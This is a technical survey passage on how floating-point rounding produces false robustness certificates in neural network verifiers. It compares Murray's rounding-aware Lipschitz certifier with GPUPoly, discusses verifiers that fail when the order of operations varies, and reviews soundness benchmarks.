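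The certifiers by Tobler and colleagues and by Murray do not use semidefinite programs, so the easiest Lipschitz certificate to check is also one of the loosest.

### False certificates from correct code

A norm product usually proves a much smaller radius than the robust radius, but this slack does not always absorb the network's rounding errors. Murray tested the three networks that Tobler and colleagues had used, searching near the decision boundary until he found 30 false certificates for each. In every case, the certifier accepted an input at some radius, but the float32 program classified another input within that radius differently. These radii were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. In half precision (float16), they were between 0.0004 and 0.009.

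At the radii in the table above, Murray found no false certificates for ordinary test images. He then changed the weights as an attacker might, adding a bias of a million to every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer, much as $2^{24}$ cancels in the opening example. The Lipschitz constants stayed the same, and accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent. The certifier accepted 9,549 images at a radius of 0.3, but for 24 of them an attack found an image within that radius that the program classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates for Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10.

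The Dafny proof does not cover biases, so it does not strictly apply to the altered networks. The same constants are still valid for them in real arithmetic, so the failures are due to rounding alone. The 30 tiny counterexamples per network come from the original models, which have no biases.

### Subtracting an allowance for rounding

Murray's corrected certificate keeps the real-arithmetic constant and subtracts a separate allowance from the margin. If $\hat g_j(x)$ is the margin over rival $j$ according to the program's scores, the check is

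$$\hat g_j(x) - L_j\,\varepsilon - (E_{\text{centre}} + E_{\text{ball}}) > 0 .$$

The first allowance, $E_{\text{centre}}$, bounds the difference between the program's margin and the exact margin at $x$. The second, $E_{\text{ball}}$, bounds that difference at every input in the ball. The proof uses $E_{\text{centre}}$ to relate the program's margin at $x$ to the exact margin, the Lipschitz constant to bound how much the exact margin changes between $x$ and another input in the ball, and $E_{\text{ball}}$ to relate the exact margin at that input to the program's.

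The certifier computes both allowances by following the error through the network. Leaving out some very small terms, the error after layer $\ell$ is at most

$$D_\ell \approx \lVert W_\ell\rVert_2\, D_{\ell-1} + (n_\ell + 1)\,u\,\big\lVert\, |W_\ell|\, \big\rVert_2\; r_{\ell-1} + u\,\lVert b_\ell\rVert_2 .$$

Here $u$ is $2^{-24}$ for float32, $n_\ell$ is the number of values entering the layer, $r_{\ell-1}$ bounds their Euclidean length, and $|W_\ell|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Each layer amplifies earlier errors and adds new ones in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. In the opening example, the two allowances are about 4 each, and together they exceed the program's margin of 1.5. The check therefore rejects the input at every radius, even though the actual error is only 1.

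The theorem covers feed-forward networks whose activation functions add no rounding error, such as ReLU but not tanh. It assumes rounding to the nearest representable number, and the certifier checks that no value overflows. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant, but the certifier is a separate Python program without a machine-checked proof. An L-infinity version of the certificate remains future work.

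The cost in certified images depends strongly on the task:

| Dataset | Euclidean radius | Real arithmetic | With allowances | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters), 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
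| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in float64 before deployment and used measured errors and activation sizes instead of some worst-case estimates.

Murray's averages give a rough estimate of the lost radius, which he does not report. On CIFAR-10, the rounding allowances remove 1.09 times as much margin as a perturbation of 0.141 does, so they shorten the radius by about 0.15. A CIFAR-10 image therefore needs about twice the required radius in real arithmetic to pass. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers but loses only about 0.024. Its input vectors are about a third as long as CIFAR-10's, and rounding errors grow with the size of the values. The correction removes every certificate in float16 and none in float64.

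### Rounding outwards in region methods

GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly described in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2021), accounts for rounding throughout the analysis. It stores each coefficient of a linear bound as an interval and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, which covers rounding errors in the verifier's own arithmetic. To cover the network's rounding as well, it widens every term of a sum to the next representable number. Together these steps double the memory needed and more than double the number of operations.

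Many other verifiers take no such precautions. Müller and colleagues describe the CROWN-IBP implementation they tested as unsound in floating point. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou and nnenum among the tools that assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, however, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) say that CROWN and related methods do bound the exact output correctly. They argue that this is still the wrong target, because the deployed program's output also depends on the precision and order of its operations.

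Parallel hardware can change the order of floating-point additions from one run to the next, and this can change the result. In double precision, $(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53}$ gives 0, while $(2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1$ gives 1. A verifier that uses the second order and rounds outwards obtains an interval containing only 1. That interval is correct for the exact sum but excludes the 0 that a program using the first order returns.

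Müller and colleagues intend GPUPoly's widening to cover every order of operations. It covers this sum, but not a longer one. If the program adds ten ones to $2^{53}$, one at a time, and then subtracts $2^{53}$, it still returns 0. A verifier that cancels the two large terms first gets a lower limit of about 7, even after widening every term. Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound when the order can vary. They also built networks that detect the precision or order of the operations and change their behaviour in response, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks.

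Solver-based tools have failed because of rounding errors both in the network and in the solver. Murray recounts that Jia and Rinard obtained false certificates from complete verifiers by choosing inputs almost exactly at the tested distance from the decision boundary, where a complete verifier has almost no slack to absorb the network's rounding errors. According to Szász and colleagues, Zombori and colleagues instead exploited numerical errors inside a mixed-integer solver.

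### The two families in single precision

Murray compared his certifier with GPUPoly on five networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants. He gave GPUPoly the L-infinity ball of radius $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$, which fits inside the Euclidean ball of radius $\varepsilon$, so a certificate from either method covers at least the smaller ball. The table shows the share of images that each network classifies correctly and each method certifies. The Lipschitz results for float32 include the measurements made before deployment.

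| Dataset | L-infinity radius | Lipschitz, real | GPUPoly, real | Lipschitz, float32 | GPUPoly, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0107 | 95.40% | 97.09% | 95.31% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.0089 | 79.54% | 49.43% | 79.08% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0025 | 35.95% | 41.26% | 27.52% | 3.00% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.0107 | 75.37% | 74.46% | 75.01% | 52.13% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.0107 | 71.25% | 54.54% | 70.06% | 0.69% |

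Even in real arithmetic, the converted norm product certifies more images than GPUPoly on three of the five networks. On trained networks, a Lipschitz certificate can therefore beat DeepPoly's bounds even in the L-infinity norm, where region methods usually do better. A region method with optimised slopes or branch-and-bound might still certify more images than the norm product.

Allowing for rounding error in float32 widens the difference between the two tools. GPUPoly adds an allowance at every product, and these allowances grow through the analysis, whereas the Lipschitz certificate subtracts its allowances from the final margin. The last column favours GPUPoly, because Murray modified the tool to count only part of the float32 rounding error. GPUPoly's own float32 mode certifies 90.46 percent on MNIST and at most 0.02 percent on each of the other networks. In float64, neither tool loses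 a certificate to rounding.

### Tests with known answers

A test made up only of safe regions measures how much a verifier can prove, which depends on its precision and speed. It can't reveal unsoundness, because a program that declared every region safe would get a perfect score. Testing soundness requires unsafe regions, though a verifier that never proves anything would pass that test.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built 225 regions intended to be safe by construction. Some use pairs of neurons whose inputs have a fixed positive sum, such as $1 + x$ and $1 - x$. At least one neuron in each pair is always on, but a method that bounds them separately may allow both to be off. PyRAT proved all 14 regions built this way safe, α,β-CROWN proved 13 and Marabou proved two. Of all 225 regions, α,β-CROWN proved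 193 and NeuralSAT proved 188. Each tool had ten minutes per region, and some of the five tools could not read every type of network.

Several verifiers also wrongly reported safe regions as unsafe, for instance at 99.9 percent of the exact robust radius. In a binary search, such an error makes the final radius too small, but still safe. Some of the labels are less certain than the title suggests, because the exact radii come from a mixed-integer solver and, for the polynomial networks, Troxell and colleagues relied on a numerical search that can miss boundary points.

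A separate test on unsafe regions exposed a more serious fault in a popular verifier, which mishandled specifications that combine several output conditions with "or" and declared unsafe regions safe. The developers have since fixed it. The annual verification competition could miss such an error, because a region counts as safe there if no tool finds a valid counterexample.

Murray's counterexamples test the soundness of his own certifier, which rejected all of them, including the 598 false certificates for the altered networks. Users can run a similar test by attacking the deployed program, on its actual hardware, within a radius that a verifier has proved safe. One adversarial example refutes the certificate, but a failed attack does not confirm it.
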